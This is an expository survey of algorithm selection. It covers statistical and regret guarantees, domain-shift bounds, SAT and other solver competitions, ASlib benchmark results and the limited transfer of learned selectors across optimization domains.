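Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, treat choosing an algorithm as a problem in statistics. They assume instances come independently from one unknown source. The learner runs every algorithm on a sample of these instances and keeps the one with the best average performance. The guarantee holds only if the sample is large enough for the averages to be reliable.

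Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1. After m instances, the probability that one algorithm's average differs from its true expected score by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²), by a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality. With k algorithms, the probability that at least one average is off by that much is at most k times as large. To keep this below δ, the learner needs

m ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

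For an accuracy of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 1,200 instances for ten algorithms and about 2,100 for 1,000 algorithms. The algorithm the learner picks is then within 0.1 of the best one, because its average may be up to 0.05 too high and the best algorithm's average up to 0.05 too low.

Improving accuracy takes far more additional instances than adding algorithms does. Estimating the average performance of ten algorithms to within 0.01 takes about 30,000 instances. For solvers with a time limit of 5,000 seconds, the estimated average can still be off by up to 50 seconds. Every algorithm has to run on every instance, so the 1,200 instances for ten algorithms require 12,000 runs, and the 2,100 for a thousand algorithms require more than two million.

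To choose an algorithm for each instance, rather than find the single best one overall, the learner has to compare maps from features to algorithms. If the features sort instances into 100 groups, ten algorithms allow 10^100 different maps. The number of instances needed depends only on the logarithm of this number, so about 47,000 are enough, or 39 times as many as for choosing one algorithm. Gupta and Roughgarden prove a more general result, in which the complexity of the learning problem grows at most in proportion to the number of possible feature values. The guarantee compares the selector only with the best map from those features. If the features are only weakly related to performance, even that map may hardly improve on the single best algorithm.

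The logarithm makes large portfolios look almost free, but this depends on someone having fixed the list of algorithms in advance. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, study the more usual case in which the same training instances determine both the portfolio and the selector. Their algorithms are versions of one program with different values of a numerical setting. For scores between 0 and 1, the gap between average performance in training and expected performance on new instances is at most about

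√((d + κ log t) / N)

where N is the number of training instances, κ is the size of the portfolio, d measures the complexity of the selector, and t is the largest number of distinct stretches into which the range of settings divides, with constant performance on each stretch. The portfolio size κ now appears directly instead of through its logarithm, because every added member is another value to fit to the data. In common selectors, d grows with κ too, since they fit a separate performance model for each member.

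Balcan and colleagues also prove that the gap is about this large in the worst case, even if the selector has almost nothing to learn. In their example, instances are numbers between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule sorts them into κ intervals. Training only picks one of two settings for each interval. These κ independent picks can produce any pattern of good and bad results on κ suitably placed instances, so a good result on a small sample may be an accident. The example is artificial because one setting in each pair is never worse than the other, and a designer who knew this would always use it.

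Overfitting also occurred in a realistic experiment. Balcan and colleagues used CPLEX, a commercial solver for optimization problems with whole-number variables, and varied a setting that influences how it splits a problem into parts. The instances were auctions in which bidders want bundles of goods, half from each of two generators. A selector used 140 features to predict the size of CPLEX's search tree under each setting in a portfolio, and picked the setting with the smallest predicted tree. With 200,000 training instances, performance on new auctions improved as the portfolio grew to ten settings, the largest number tried at that sample size, but it fell further behind training performance. With 100 or 1,000 training instances and portfolios of up to 20 settings, performance on new auctions worsened beyond a certain portfolio size. The larger portfolio always contained a better setting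 for some instances, but the selector made more mistakes in finding it.

All these results require new instances to come from the same source as the training instances. They justify using a selector on more auctions from the same two generators, but guarantee nothing for a third generator, let alone a new domain.

### Learning from a running record

Research on prediction with expert advice does not assume that events come from a fixed source. In each round, every method in a pool of m predicts the next event. The learner makes its own prediction from theirs and from their past scores, and then the event occurs. Regret is the average score of the best method in the pool minus the learner's average score.

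Following whichever method has the best record does not guarantee low regret. Suppose method A is wrong in odd rounds and right in even ones, B does the opposite, and the learner follows A when they are tied. In round 1 the learner follows A, which is wrong. B is now ahead, so in round 2 the learner follows B, which is also wrong. The methods are then tied again, and the pattern repeats. The learner is wrong in every round, even though each method is right half the time.

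A weighted average of the predictions avoids this trap. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, describes a version in which a method's weight grows exponentially with its past success. After n rounds,

average score of the best method − average score of the learner ≤ 1.77 · √(ln m / n)

for every possible sequence of events and every pool of m methods. With ten methods, the regret is at most 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. In the example, the weights of A and B stay close together, so the learner's prediction stays near the midpoint between theirs, and its average error is close to one half, like theirs.

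The learner in this result is an ensemble, and the bound requires a measure of error under which the error from averaging two predictions is never greater than the average of their separate errors. A system that must commit to one method can pick at random, using the weights as probabilities. The bound then applies to its expected score, provided that events do not depend on what it picks. Both versions must see every method's prediction in every round and then learn the right answer. If the system learns only how its chosen method performed, guarantees are still possible, but with somewhat higher regret. Gupta and Roughgarden show that for some natural infinite families of algorithms, no learner can keep its regret low in the worst case, because a tiny change in a setting can abruptly change performance.

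The regret bound compares the learner only with the single best method, the one that does best when used in every round. In the example, the single best is right half the time, while an oracle would be right every time. A learner with no regret could therefore close none of the gap between them. Schurz allows a promising feature-based selector to be added to the pool as another method. The regret bound then ensures that the learner does not fall far behind that selector, but it does not prove that the selector is good.

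The bound still holds when the domain changes, but this may not help a user much. Suppose method A is 2,000 points ahead of B after 10,000 SAT formulas, and B then scores 0.2 points more per instance in a new domain. B needs 10,000 new instances to catch up, and until then A is still the single best method over the whole sequence. Other versions of the bound compare the learner with the best sequence of methods that switches a limited number of times. Regret against that sequence also shrinks toward zero if the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Such a selector can adapt to a new domain, but only after receiving feedback there and only if its pool already contains a method that works.

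### Does past success justify a choice?

Schurz, a philosopher, uses the regret bound to answer Hume's problem that an orderly past does not guarantee an orderly future. Weighting methods by past success, which he calls meta-induction, does about as well in the long run as the best method whose predictions are available, and the proof assumes nothing about the future. Ordinary induction has so far had a better record than rivals such as clairvoyance, so meta-induction supports continuing to use it. Schurz claims that meta-induction is optimal, not that it is reliable, because in a chaotic world every method may fail, including meta-induction.

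Wolpert accepts the regret bounds but denies that they justify choosing methods by past success. The bounds are compatible with his theorem because they limit how far one method can fall behind another on the same sequence, and methods with equal average performance can still differ in this way. Wolpert argues that under conventional Bayesian decision theory, such differences are no reason to prefer a method. He also considers the bounds weak for actual science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and seldom change their choice.

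Much like Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Schurz (2023) replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that averaging equally over all sequences or all priors amounts to adopting a uniform prior. He adds that this prior gives zero probability to the infinite sequences in which meta-induction outperforms inferior methods. There are uncountably many such sequences, and Schurz argues that intelligent prediction has a chance only in these. For finite numbers of rounds, he argues that the small regret is worth accepting because meta-induction scores highly in orderly environments and protects against heavy losses in disorderly ones.

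Schurz also responds to anti-cross-validation, Wolpert's procedure that keeps the worst performer and wins under some priors. He argues that meta-induction could add this procedure to its pool and would then nearly match it. This works against any particular rival, but the enlarged learner has its own opposite outside the pool, so the guarantee can never cover every rival at once.

Neither side disputes the mathematics. A bound on regret is valuable to someone who believes that a pool contains a good method but does not know which one, and Wolpert's average over all sequences is no reason to discard the bound. But the bound gives no reason to believe that the pool contains a good method, and Schurz himself says that meta-induction cannot succeed without competent candidates.

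His second step is more vulnerable. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, finds no convincing argument that the justification of meta-induction carries over to ordinary induction. Schurz discusses the philosopher Shogenji's point that a method that copies ordinary induction until tomorrow and then predicts the opposite has the same record today as ordinary induction. Schurz replies that nobody has ever used such a method, and that the learner can guard against such switches by tracking the ordinary methods from which a switching method is built, as long as switches are rare enough. Algorithm selection faces a practical version of this difficulty. Two selectors with identical records on industrial formulas may make opposite choices on the first instance from another domain, and nobody can tell from their shared record which is right.

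### Entering a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for this situation. It applies to rules that assign one of two labels, so it fits a selector that chooses between two solvers, where the right label is the faster one. The source is the domain in which the selector was trained, and the target is the new one. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the number of instances grows,

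target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + λ

Source error is the selector's share of wrong choices in the old domain, which its designers can measure. Divergence compares the features of instances in the two domains. Two rules in the selector's family may disagree on a larger share of instances in one domain than in the other, and half the divergence is the largest such difference for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the family achieves.

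The proof compares the selector with this joint rule. In the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Moving to the target can increase their disagreement by at most half the divergence. Adding the joint rule's errors gives the bound.

Designers can estimate the divergence without running any solvers in the new domain by training a classifier to tell instances from the two domains apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the divergence is low. If it separates them perfectly, half the divergence is 1, and the bound permits an error of 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Instances from dissimilar domains will often be this easy to separate by their features.

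The uncontrolled term is λ. Suppose that in both domains half the formulas have a low ratio of clauses to variables and half have a high one. In the source, solver A is faster when the ratio is low and solver B is faster when it is high. In the target, the reverse is true. A selector that makes no errors in the source then makes the wrong choice on every target instance, even though the divergence is zero because the features look the same in both domains. Any rule's error rates in the two domains add up to 100%, because every correct choice in one domain is a mistake in the other, so λ is 1. The bound is correct, but nobody could know λ without running both solvers in the target domain.

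Ben-David and colleagues focus on cases where λ is small, such as moving a spam filter to a new user, since people largely agree about what counts as spam. The corresponding assumption for a selector is that the same features favor the same algorithms in both domains. That requires the domains to share features and algorithms, which SAT formulas and delivery routes do not. The bound also counts every wrong choice equally, so a low target error does not ensure that the selector beats the single best algorithm.

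Some systems make the domains look more alike by learning a description of instances from which a classifier can no longer tell source from target. This lowers the divergence but does not solve the problem, because it may raise λ at the same time, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out. The text also gives an impossibility result for targets that contain kinds of instances missing from the source. Two target domains can both be consistent with all of the selector's training data and still require different choices on the missing kinds, so no amount of source data can determine which choice is right.

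Results from the new domain can. Ben-David and colleagues analyze learners that minimize a weighted error, with weight α on labeled target instances and 1 − α on source instances. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most

(1 − α) · (½ · divergence + λ)

Raising α therefore reduces the influence of λ, even if λ remains unknown. But it also makes the selector depend more on the target sample, which is usually small, and less on what it learned from the source. At α = 1, the λ term disappears, and the selector has to learn the new domain from scratch.

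## How well does selection work inside one domain?

Inside one domain, new instances often come from much the same source as old ones, and selection has a good record under these conditions. The winners of two competitions between selectors, in 2015 and 2017, closed on average a little over 60% of the gap between the single best solver and the oracle. But the results range from closing nearly the whole gap on some benchmarks to doing worse than the single best solver on others, and selectors have often struggled with industrial SAT formulas.

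*ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) reports figures from the 2014 SAT Competition, where 35 solvers attempted 300 formulas from applications. The best solver, Lingeling, solved 77% of them. Choosing the right solver for each formula would have raised that to 92%, or about 45 more formulas.

### Building a selector

A builder starts by running every solver in the portfolio on several hundred or several thousand training formulas and recording the times. If runs that hit the time limit count as ten times the limit, researchers call the resulting average PAR10, for penalized average runtime:

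PAR10 = (total time on solved instances + 10 × time limit × number of unsolved instances) / number of instances

Suppose the limit is 5,000 seconds and a solver handles 80 of 100 formulas in 500 seconds each. Its PAR10 is (80 × 500 + 20 × 50,000)/100 = 10,400 seconds. Halving its time on the 80 solved formulas would improve the score by only 200 seconds, while solving one more formula in 4,000 seconds would improve it by 460. PAR10 therefore mostly measures how many instances a solver finishes. The SAT Competition's 2026 rules, in *Competition Tracks*, use PAR-2, which sets the penalty at twice the limit. Under PAR-2, solving the extra formula would improve the score by only 60 seconds, while halving the times would still improve it by 200.

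Next, the builder computes features for every training formula and records how long that takes, which varies widely by feature. For one set of random formulas in ASlib, counting clauses and variables took almost no time. Computing features of a graph that links clauses with shared variables took nearly nine seconds on average and failed on 37% of the formulas. The 2012 version of SATzilla, the best-known selector for SAT, guards against this with a small model that uses only the numbers of clauses and variables to predict whether the remaining features can be computed quickly enough. If not, SATzilla runs a fixed backup solver.

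The builder then fits a model that connects features to performance. Kerschke and colleagues write that the 2007 version of SATzilla used a separate regression to predict each solver's running time. Such a regression is fitted to be accurate for every formula, although the choice of solver matters much only for some.

The 2012 version takes a vote over pairs of solvers instead. Its 31 solvers form 465 pairs, and for each pair SATzilla learns to predict from the features which solver will be faster. Each training formula is weighted by the time that a wrong choice would waste. If solver A takes 10 seconds and solver B takes 12, the formula has a weight of 2. If B reaches the 5,000-second limit, the weight is at least 4,990.

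Nearest-neighbour selectors, such as ZeroFolio, use solvers' records on similar training instances instead of predictions. Sunny, a selector originally for constraint problems, uses these instances to divide the available time among solvers. If solver A solved six of them and solver B solved three, A gets twice as much time as B.

The short fixed schedule that most selectors run first can solve many of the problems. Kerschke and colleagues report that SATzilla's one or two pre-solvers from 2007 solved between 32% and 62% of the formulas in at most seven seconds. The builder leaves such formulas out of the training data, so the model trains only on cases where it will have to pick a solver. If the pre-solvers fail on a new formula, SATzilla computes the formula's features and runs the solver that the model picks, with the backup solver in reserve.

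### What portfolios have won

SATzilla's first version earned two second places and one third place in the 2003 SAT competition. Its successor won three categories in 2007, all for random or crafted formulas rather than industrial ones, and was the first selection system to beat stand-alone SAT solvers. Lindauer and colleagues list further first places for SATzilla in 2009 and 2012. SATzilla's builders trained a separate selector for each category of formula, but a rival called 3S used the same selector in every category and won seven medals in 2011, two of them gold.

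Portfolios also won competitions in other domains. Sunny's system won the open track of the MiniZinc Challenge, an annual contest for constraint solvers, in 2015, 2016 and 2017. In answer set programming, a form of logic programming, portfolio systems won a competition track in 2011 and the competition in 2015. In AI planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, portfolios won tracks of the international competition in 2011, 2014 and 2018.

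Some of the planning winners relied little on accurate selection. The 2011 winner, Fast Downward Stone Soup, ran the same schedule of planners on every problem. The 2014 winner, IBaCoP2, predicted which of its 12 planners were likely to succeed, then ran the top five for a fifth of the time each. It could still solve a problem if four of the five failed, as long as the other finished in its share of the time. The 2018 winner, Delfi, instead chose one planner for each problem.

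### Results on shared benchmarks

Solver competitions are awkward for measuring selection. Bischl and colleagues point out that organisers favour instances that are hard for current solvers, while users also meet easy ones, and that the instances change every year. Their alternative, ASlib, is a public library of recorded running times and instance features that lets researchers test a selector without running any solvers. The version they describe has 17 benchmarks from six areas. Most come from publications that had already reported gains from selection, so good results on them are partly due to how the benchmarks were chosen.

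Bischl and colleagues tried seven simple selectors on these benchmarks and included the time spent computing features. The best, a random forest that predicted each solver's running time, came first on 13 benchmarks. It closed 65% of the gap on average, ranging from 1% on industrial formulas from 2011 to 91% on one set of constraint problems. A method that grouped similar instances and assigned one solver to each group closed only 22% and did worse than the single best solver on three of the SAT benchmarks. A single regression tree scored −50% on random formulas from 2012.

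The two selection competitions used ASlib's format and had eight entries each. The table shows the results from Lindauer and colleagues' report, converted to gap closed. The goal in MaxSAT is to find an assignment that satisfies as many of a formula's clauses as possible. Quantified formulas add "for all" and "there exists" to ordinary logical formulas. The travelling thief problem combines planning a route with packing a knapsack.

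| Year | Benchmark | Best entry | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | SAT 2011, random | 96% | 92% |
| 2015 | Constraint problems, with translations to SAT | 95% | 84% |
| 2015 | Quantified formulas | 91% | 85% |
| 2015 | MaxSAT | 86% | 82% |
| 2015 | Constraint problems, two solvers | 86% | 77% |
| 2015 | SAT 2012, crafted | 75% | 68% |
| 2015 | SAT 2012, all types | 73% | 62% |
| 2015 | Answer set programming | 72% | 69% |
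| 2015 | Stacking containers | 71% | 65% |
| 2015 | SAT 2011, crafted | 70% | 66% |
| 2015 | SAT 2012, industrial | 41% | 10% |
| 2015 | SAT 2012, random | 23% | 0% |
| 2015 | SAT 2011, industrial | 13% | 0% |
| 2017 | Constraint problems, scored by solution quality | 98% | −59% |
| 2017 | Constraint problems, scored by time | 95% | 59% |
| 2017 | MaxSAT, weighted clauses | 92% | 49% |
| 2017 | Learning Bayesian networks | 85% | 75% |
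| 2017 | Quantified formulas | 85% | 57% |
| 2017 | Travelling thief | 85% | 67% |
| 2017 | SAT 2012, all types | 69% | 58% |
| 2017 | MaxSAT, unweighted clauses | 59% | 51% |
| 2017 | Mixed integer programming | 51% | 44% |
| 2017 | SAT 2003–2016, industrial | 35% | 23% |
| 2017 | Machine-learning methods | 22% | 0% |

The column of best entries overstates how well selection works, because it picks the winner on each benchmark in hindsight, while a user has to choose one selector beforehand. The overall winner in 2017, ASAP.v2, closed 62% of the gap on average, but two other entries did much worse than always running the single best solver, with averages of −110% and −151%. One of them scored −748% on weighted MaxSAT. A programming error reduced another entry's average from 43% to 7%.

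Luck also played a part in the 98% in the table, which ASAP.v2 achieved on constraint problems scored by solution quality. Lindauer and colleagues later reran ASAP.v2 on those problems with 1,500 different random seeds, and fewer than one in 200 did as well. With a typical seed, it would have ranked third.

In 2015, by contrast, the choice of selector mattered little. A plain, untuned selector that the organisers built from regressions on pairs of solvers closed about 60% of the gap, and the winner closed 63%. Giving AutoFolio, which searches automatically for a good selector design, 48 hours of training instead of 12 raised its score by only 1.5 percentage points. None of the differences between the eight entries was statistically significant, although with only 13 benchmarks the test could easily have missed a real one.

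The weakest results have several causes. Most of the best solvers for the 2012 random formulas make random choices, and the benchmark records only one run of each, so part of the gap to the oracle is luck. Lindauer and colleagues advise against using that benchmark. Industrial formulas often take a large share of the time limit even with a good solver, so splitting the time among several solvers, as Sunny does, may leave none of them with enough.

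Selection could improve results very little on the benchmark of machine-learning methods, because the oracle was only 2% better than the single best method. A random forest that the organisers trained as a check performed worse than the single best method on 18 of 100 random splits of the data. On half of the 100 splits, it closed no more than 10% of the gap between the single best method and the oracle.

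### Better single solvers and rules against portfolios

Bischl and colleagues describe a backlash from some of the people whose solvers the selectors used, who felt that selectors' overwhelming wins drew attention away from new solvers. The SAT Challenge's *Results* (2012) list separate application-track awards for the best single-engine solver, Glucose, and the best portfolio, SATzilla. From 2013, the SAT competitions excluded solvers that explicitly combined more than two components, though organisers later allowed portfolios in a special track.

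The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* still ban "pure portfolios", which combine core solvers by different groups of authors. Other combinations may enter if their components use different methods, such as tree search and local repair, or if the entrants wrote all the code themselves. The Cloud track, for solvers that run on many machines, has no such limits.

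Meanwhile, single solvers have kept improving. Biere (2023) reran 25 past competition winners, the earliest from 1992, on the same hardware and presented the results as evidence that SAT solvers keep getting faster. Biere's group develops Kissat, which won all three categories of the main track in 2024. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024) notes that the runners-up were far behind, although they descended from earlier versions of Kissat. Solvers this closely related are more likely to fail on the same formulas, so a selector gains less by choosing among them.

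*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar picture a year later. The top three solvers in the main track all had Kissat in their names. AE-Kissat-MAB won with 327 of 400 formulas solved, six more than the solver in second place. It was clearly the best on satisfiable formulas, with 173 solved, but CaDiCaL solved more of the unsatisfiable ones, 161 to 154. A selector given the list of satisfiable formulas in advance could have used AE-Kissat-MAB for those and CaDiCaL for the rest, solving 173 + 161 = 334, only seven more than the winner. This does not show that the large gap of 2014 has closed. Solvers also differ within each group, so the oracle over all 26 entries could have solved more than 334.

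Solver developers also adopt one another's techniques. In the SAT Competition of 2023, SBVA-CaDiCaL came first on satisfiable formulas. It adds a step that rewrites the formula before running CaDiCaL, a solver by Biere's group. By 2025, several entries from other teams had SBVA in their names, including the one that came third in the parallel track. A combination of Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that detects and removes symmetries in a formula, finished outside the top three in 2025. According to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the Karlsruhe SAT research group SAtRes, a newer combination of the two won the main track in 2026 with 276 formulas solved. Such a system applies both tools in sequence, so it gains from combining methods without needing a selector.

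Some selection now also happens inside solvers. The name of the 2025 winner includes "MAB", the usual abbreviation for multi-armed bandit, a rule that repeatedly chooses among options based on how well each has worked so far. This suggests that the solver adjusts its own strategy during a run. A selector that chooses only among whole solvers would count this solver, with all its internal strategies, as one member of its portfolio.

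The SAtRes group's system, Mallob, won the parallel track in 2026 by running many Kissat solvers that share their deductions. It solved 300 formulas, each within 1,000 seconds on 32 processor cores. SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025) explains that "naps" in the title of the group's 2025 solver description, "MallobSat naps", is short for "not a portfolio solver". Solvers that exchange deductions can finish formulas that none of them would finish alone, unlike solvers that only run side by side.

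These victories do not show that selectors have become obsolete. The main track's rules barred pure portfolios of the leading solvers, so its results cannot show how one would have done. The Cloud track would accept one, but the organisers did not hold it in 2025, and Mallob was the only qualified entrant in 2026. ASlib provides indirect evidence. On 300 industrial formulas from 2015, with 28 solvers, the best simple selector closed 49% of the gap. If a selector had closed the same share of the 45-formula gap in 2014, it would have solved about 22 more formulas than Lingeling, well above the six-formula margin that decided the main track in 2025. It is unknown whether a selector could still gain that much over today's solvers.

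Constraint solving has a more open contest, because the MiniZinc (2026) rules still admit portfolios to the open class. The rules also enter parallel solvers in that class automatically, so the two kinds of system compete directly.

Language models can also help improve a single solver. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) presents AutoModSAT, which asks a language model up to 50 times for new search rules, tests them and keeps those that improve the solver. It reports substantial gains over Kissat on its chosen families of formulas. This is specialization rather than selection, but a selector could then choose among solvers that AutoModSAT has adapted to different families. In 2026, the SAT Competition gave AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers their own prizes and made them ineligible for the regular ones.

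### When selection pays

A portfolio needs solvers with different strengths, and having more solvers doesn't guarantee this. In Bischl and colleagues' tests on the 2012 random formulas, a selector with two of the 31 solvers did slightly better than one with all 31. On the 2012 industrial formulas, seven solvers gave nearly the same result as the full set. Many of the others performed so similarly to one another that including more than one of them added little.

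The travelling-salesman problem shows how much depends on these differences. Among solvers that prove their route is the shortest, Concorde had set the standard for more than a decade when Kerschke and colleagues wrote their survey in 2018, so a selector had nothing useful to choose. Among solvers that find very good routes without a proof, at least three were each the best on some kinds of map. The single best of these had a PAR10 of 36.30 seconds, and the oracle had 10.73. A selector achieved 16.75 seconds, including the time to compute its features, closing (36.30 − 16.75)/(36.30 − 10.73) = 76% of the gap.

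Its features were informative and took little computation. The selector used only 16 of the several hundred features that researchers had proposed, and all 16 were based on which cities are each other's nearest neighbours. An earlier selector for the same problem had closed just 10% of the gap, though with fewer solvers and fewer types of map, so better features were not the only improvement. Bischl and colleagues found that between three and nine features were enough on every ASlib benchmark, and that selectors restricted to them scored better than selectors with the full set. They warn that these scores may be too optimistic because they chose the features and measured the results on the same data.

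Even good features cannot make up for training instances that differ from the ones a selector will face. Kotthoff sees little hope of finding a good selection rule if the sample is unrepresentative. With the planners from the 2014 planning competition, Planzilla, which adapts SATzilla's method to planning, clearly beat every individual planner and came close to the oracle. But on test problems unlike its training problems, it did worse than systems that choose again after each failure, taking into account which planners have already failed.

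## Does a selector trained in one domain work in another?

Trained selectors tested in a new domain have seldom done much better than a rule that always runs the same algorithm. Even within planning, Planzilla lost its lead on problems that differed from its training problems. The methods for building selectors work more reliably across domains, because they are used to train a new selector on data from each one, but no method is best in every domain.

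Many pairs of domains share no instance features, so a selector trained in one cannot be tested in the other. *On the Utility of Probing Trajectories for Algorithm-Selection* (2024) notes that travelling-salesman and knapsack problems, for example, have no features in common. Black-box optimization avoids this obstacle. Its algorithms, called optimizers, look for the lowest value of a function of several numbers, and they can learn about the function only by evaluating it at chosen points. The same optimizers and features can be used whether the function comes from a formula or a simulated robot. These features, called landscape features, summarize a sample of points and their values, for example by how well a straight line fits them or how close together the best points lie.

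### From test functions to robots and drones

Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (*Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, 2026) trained selectors on one set of problems and tested them on others. Two of their four sets are synthetic. BBOB has 24 mathematical functions with 20 instances each, and CEC has 47 functions from a series of competitions, with 15 instances each. The other two are practical. One has 400 problems of planning a robot's movement through two to eight positions, and the other has 400 problems of planning a drone's path around five to twenty obstacles. All four sets come in versions with 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 dimensions, which are the numbers an optimizer has to set.

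The portfolio contained eight optimizers, and each ran ten times on every problem. If the best of the eight found a value of 2 in some run and the worst found 12, an optimizer that found 4 scored (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.2. A random forest learned to predict each optimizer's average score from 62 landscape features, and the selector picked the optimizer with the lowest prediction. The measure of success was

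selection performance = average of [1 − (score of chosen optimizer − score of best optimizer)]

which is 1 for an oracle and 0 at worst. The baseline ignored the features. It predicted that each optimizer would do as well as it had done on average in training, so it always ran the single best optimizer of the training set.

With four sets, there are 12 possible transfers at each number of dimensions. The table lists those that beat the baseline.

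| Dimensions | Successful transfers |
|---|---|
| 6 | CEC to drones, by up to 0.8; robots and drones to the synthetic sets, marginally |
| 12 | CEC to drones; BBOB to drones, with unscaled features |
| 18 | CEC to drones; robots to BBOB and CEC; BBOB to drones, with unscaled features from a small sample |
| 24 and 30 | Robots to other sets, by about 0.1 to 0.2; BBOB to robots, slightly, with scaled features from a small sample |

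### Where the gains come from

Many selectors failed to beat the baseline because they had learned to make nearly the same choices. At six dimensions, the selector trained on BBOB picked EBOwithCMAR 90% of the time, and the one trained on drone paths picked APGSK-IMODE 96% of the time. Each was the best optimizer in its training set, so the baseline picked it too. When one optimizer dominates a training set, a random forest can do well in training without learning when the others are better.

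A weak baseline can explain the largest gain without successful transfer. Selection performance cannot exceed 1, so a selector can beat the baseline by 0.8 only if the baseline scores 0.2 or less. The optimizer that did best on CEC must therefore have been close to the worst choice for those drone problems, and a selector could gain a lot by picking almost any other. The gains for selectors trained on robots and tested on other sets fit the same explanation. From 18 dimensions upward, the optimizer AGSK did best on robots, but others did best on the remaining three sets, so the baseline used the wrong optimizer there.

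Cenikj, Petelin and Eftimov (2024) found this pattern among four synthetic sets in *A cross-benchmark examination of feature-based algorithm selector generalization*. Their selectors lost to the baseline when two sets had similar performance results and the same single best optimizer, and beat it when the sets differed. A selector therefore looks most successful where the baseline is weakest. Someone with drone problems could instead run all eight optimizers on a few of them and keep the winner, and beating the best optimizer on CEC does not show that a selector would beat that winner. At six dimensions, the top two optimizers on drones had average scores only 0.012 apart, so even a rough trial would probably have found a good one.

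Cenikj and colleagues also merged the four sets and drew both training and test problems from the mixture. All the selectors then beat the baseline, and the researchers conclude that training on varied sources is the better approach for practical problems. This is good evidence that one selector can serve several domains if it has training data from each. But it could do so by recognizing which set a problem comes from and running the method that usually works best on that set. A user who knows each problem's domain can do that without a learned selector. The experiment did not test the selectors on a fifth set absent from the training data.

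It would have been easy to recognize which set a problem came from. To measure the overlap between two sets, the team paired their problems so that partners had features as similar as possible, then divided the number of pairs containing one problem from each set by the largest number possible. At six dimensions, most values were between 0 and 0.06, where 0 means that no problem had a partner from the other set. At 30 dimensions, BBOB and CEC reached 0.69, but most comparisons involving robots or drones were near zero.

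Rescaling the features increased the overlap but did not consistently improve selection. For selectors trained on CEC and used on drones at six dimensions, it reduced the gain from as much as 0.8 to between 0.1 and 0.4, perhaps because it removed useful information about absolute size. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues implies that the right choices can still differ between two domains after their features are made similar.

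Overlap between the training problems and the new ones still seems to help. In *Generalization Ability of Feature-based Performance Prediction Models* (2024), Nikolikj, Kostovska and colleagues trained models to predict how close an optimizer would get to a problem's lowest value. When a statistical test found no significant difference between the features of the training set and a new set, prediction errors on the new set tended to stay in the same range as in training. This fits a theoretical result in *Unlock the Power of Algorithm Features* (2024), where the bound on a selector's error grows with the difference between the training and new distributions. However, some of Nikolikj and colleagues' sets had only 15 to 30 problems, so the test could easily have missed real differences. Predicting each optimizer's performance accurately also doesn't guarantee choosing a good one.

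### Recognizing familiar functions

Much of the loss already appears when a selector is tested on new functions from its own benchmark. In *Transfer Learning Analysis of Multi-Class Classification for Landscape-Aware Algorithm Selection*, Škvorc, Eftimov and Korošec (2022) trained a random forest to pick the best of ten optimizers. Its accuracy was 68% when the training data included other instances of every function in the BBOB benchmark, and 21% when the test function was missing from the training data. Accuracy was 20% when the forest was trained on artificially generated functions and tested on BBOB. Always picking the genetic algorithm, which was the best optimizer on 125 of the 360 BBOB instances, would have been right 35% of the time.

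Petelin and Cenikj (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* that the easier kind of test mostly measures whether a selector can recognize functions it has already seen. Their models ranked five optimizers on BBOB, and the error was the share of optimizer pairs in the wrong order. The first column of results covers tests where the training data included other instances of the same function.

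| Input to the model | Error, familiar functions | Error, new functions |
|---|---|---|
| None (average ranks from training) | about 30% | baseline |
| 85 landscape features | 10% | about the same as baseline |
| Arbitrary statistics of the function's values | 13% | about the same as baseline |
| The function's number in the benchmark | 5% | about the same as baseline |

A function's number contains no information about its shape and is meaningless for a function outside the benchmark. Yet it was a better predictor than the landscape features, because optimizers perform similarly on all instances of a function and the model could reuse earlier results for the same function. A low error on familiar functions is therefore no evidence that the features capture what makes an optimizer suitable. Petelin and Cenikj add that features can be informative even if they do no better than arbitrary statistics.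 They also consider BBOB's functions too few and too dissimilar for a good test on new functions, so limited training data may explain some of the failure there.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) shows more directly that a model can rely on information irrelevant to the optimizers. Some optimizers use only the order of the values they find, so replacing 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 4 and 9 makes no difference to them, although it changes many landscape features. Tanaka and colleagues trained a network to predict how often one such optimizer would beat another on BBOB functions. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

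The network scored 0.85 on new instances of familiar functions. Stretching the values of the test functions without changing their order lowered the score to 0.23, even though the optimizers behaved exactly as before. A network restricted to features that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 with or without stretching. Computing the features from the ranks of the values raised this to 0.66, so removing the irrelevant information helped on the stretched functions. But for functions missing from the training data, the median R² was −0.16 or lower with every remedy tested.

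Stretching the functions hurt selection itself less. Choosing among six optimizers, the selector beat the single best optimizer in 70% of comparisons on the original functions and 60% on the stretched ones, counting each tie as half a win.

Better features have not yet solved the problem of choosing optimizers for new functions. In *Landscape Features in Single-Objective Continuous Optimization* (Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues, 2025), hand-designed landscape features did best in the easier tests, but no selector, even with features learned by neural networks, beat the single best optimizer on data unlike its training data. The paper also describes an earlier study that tested a selector on blends of BBOB functions. Its predictions were good for blends close to the training functions but got worse with distance, until they were no better than using average ranks.

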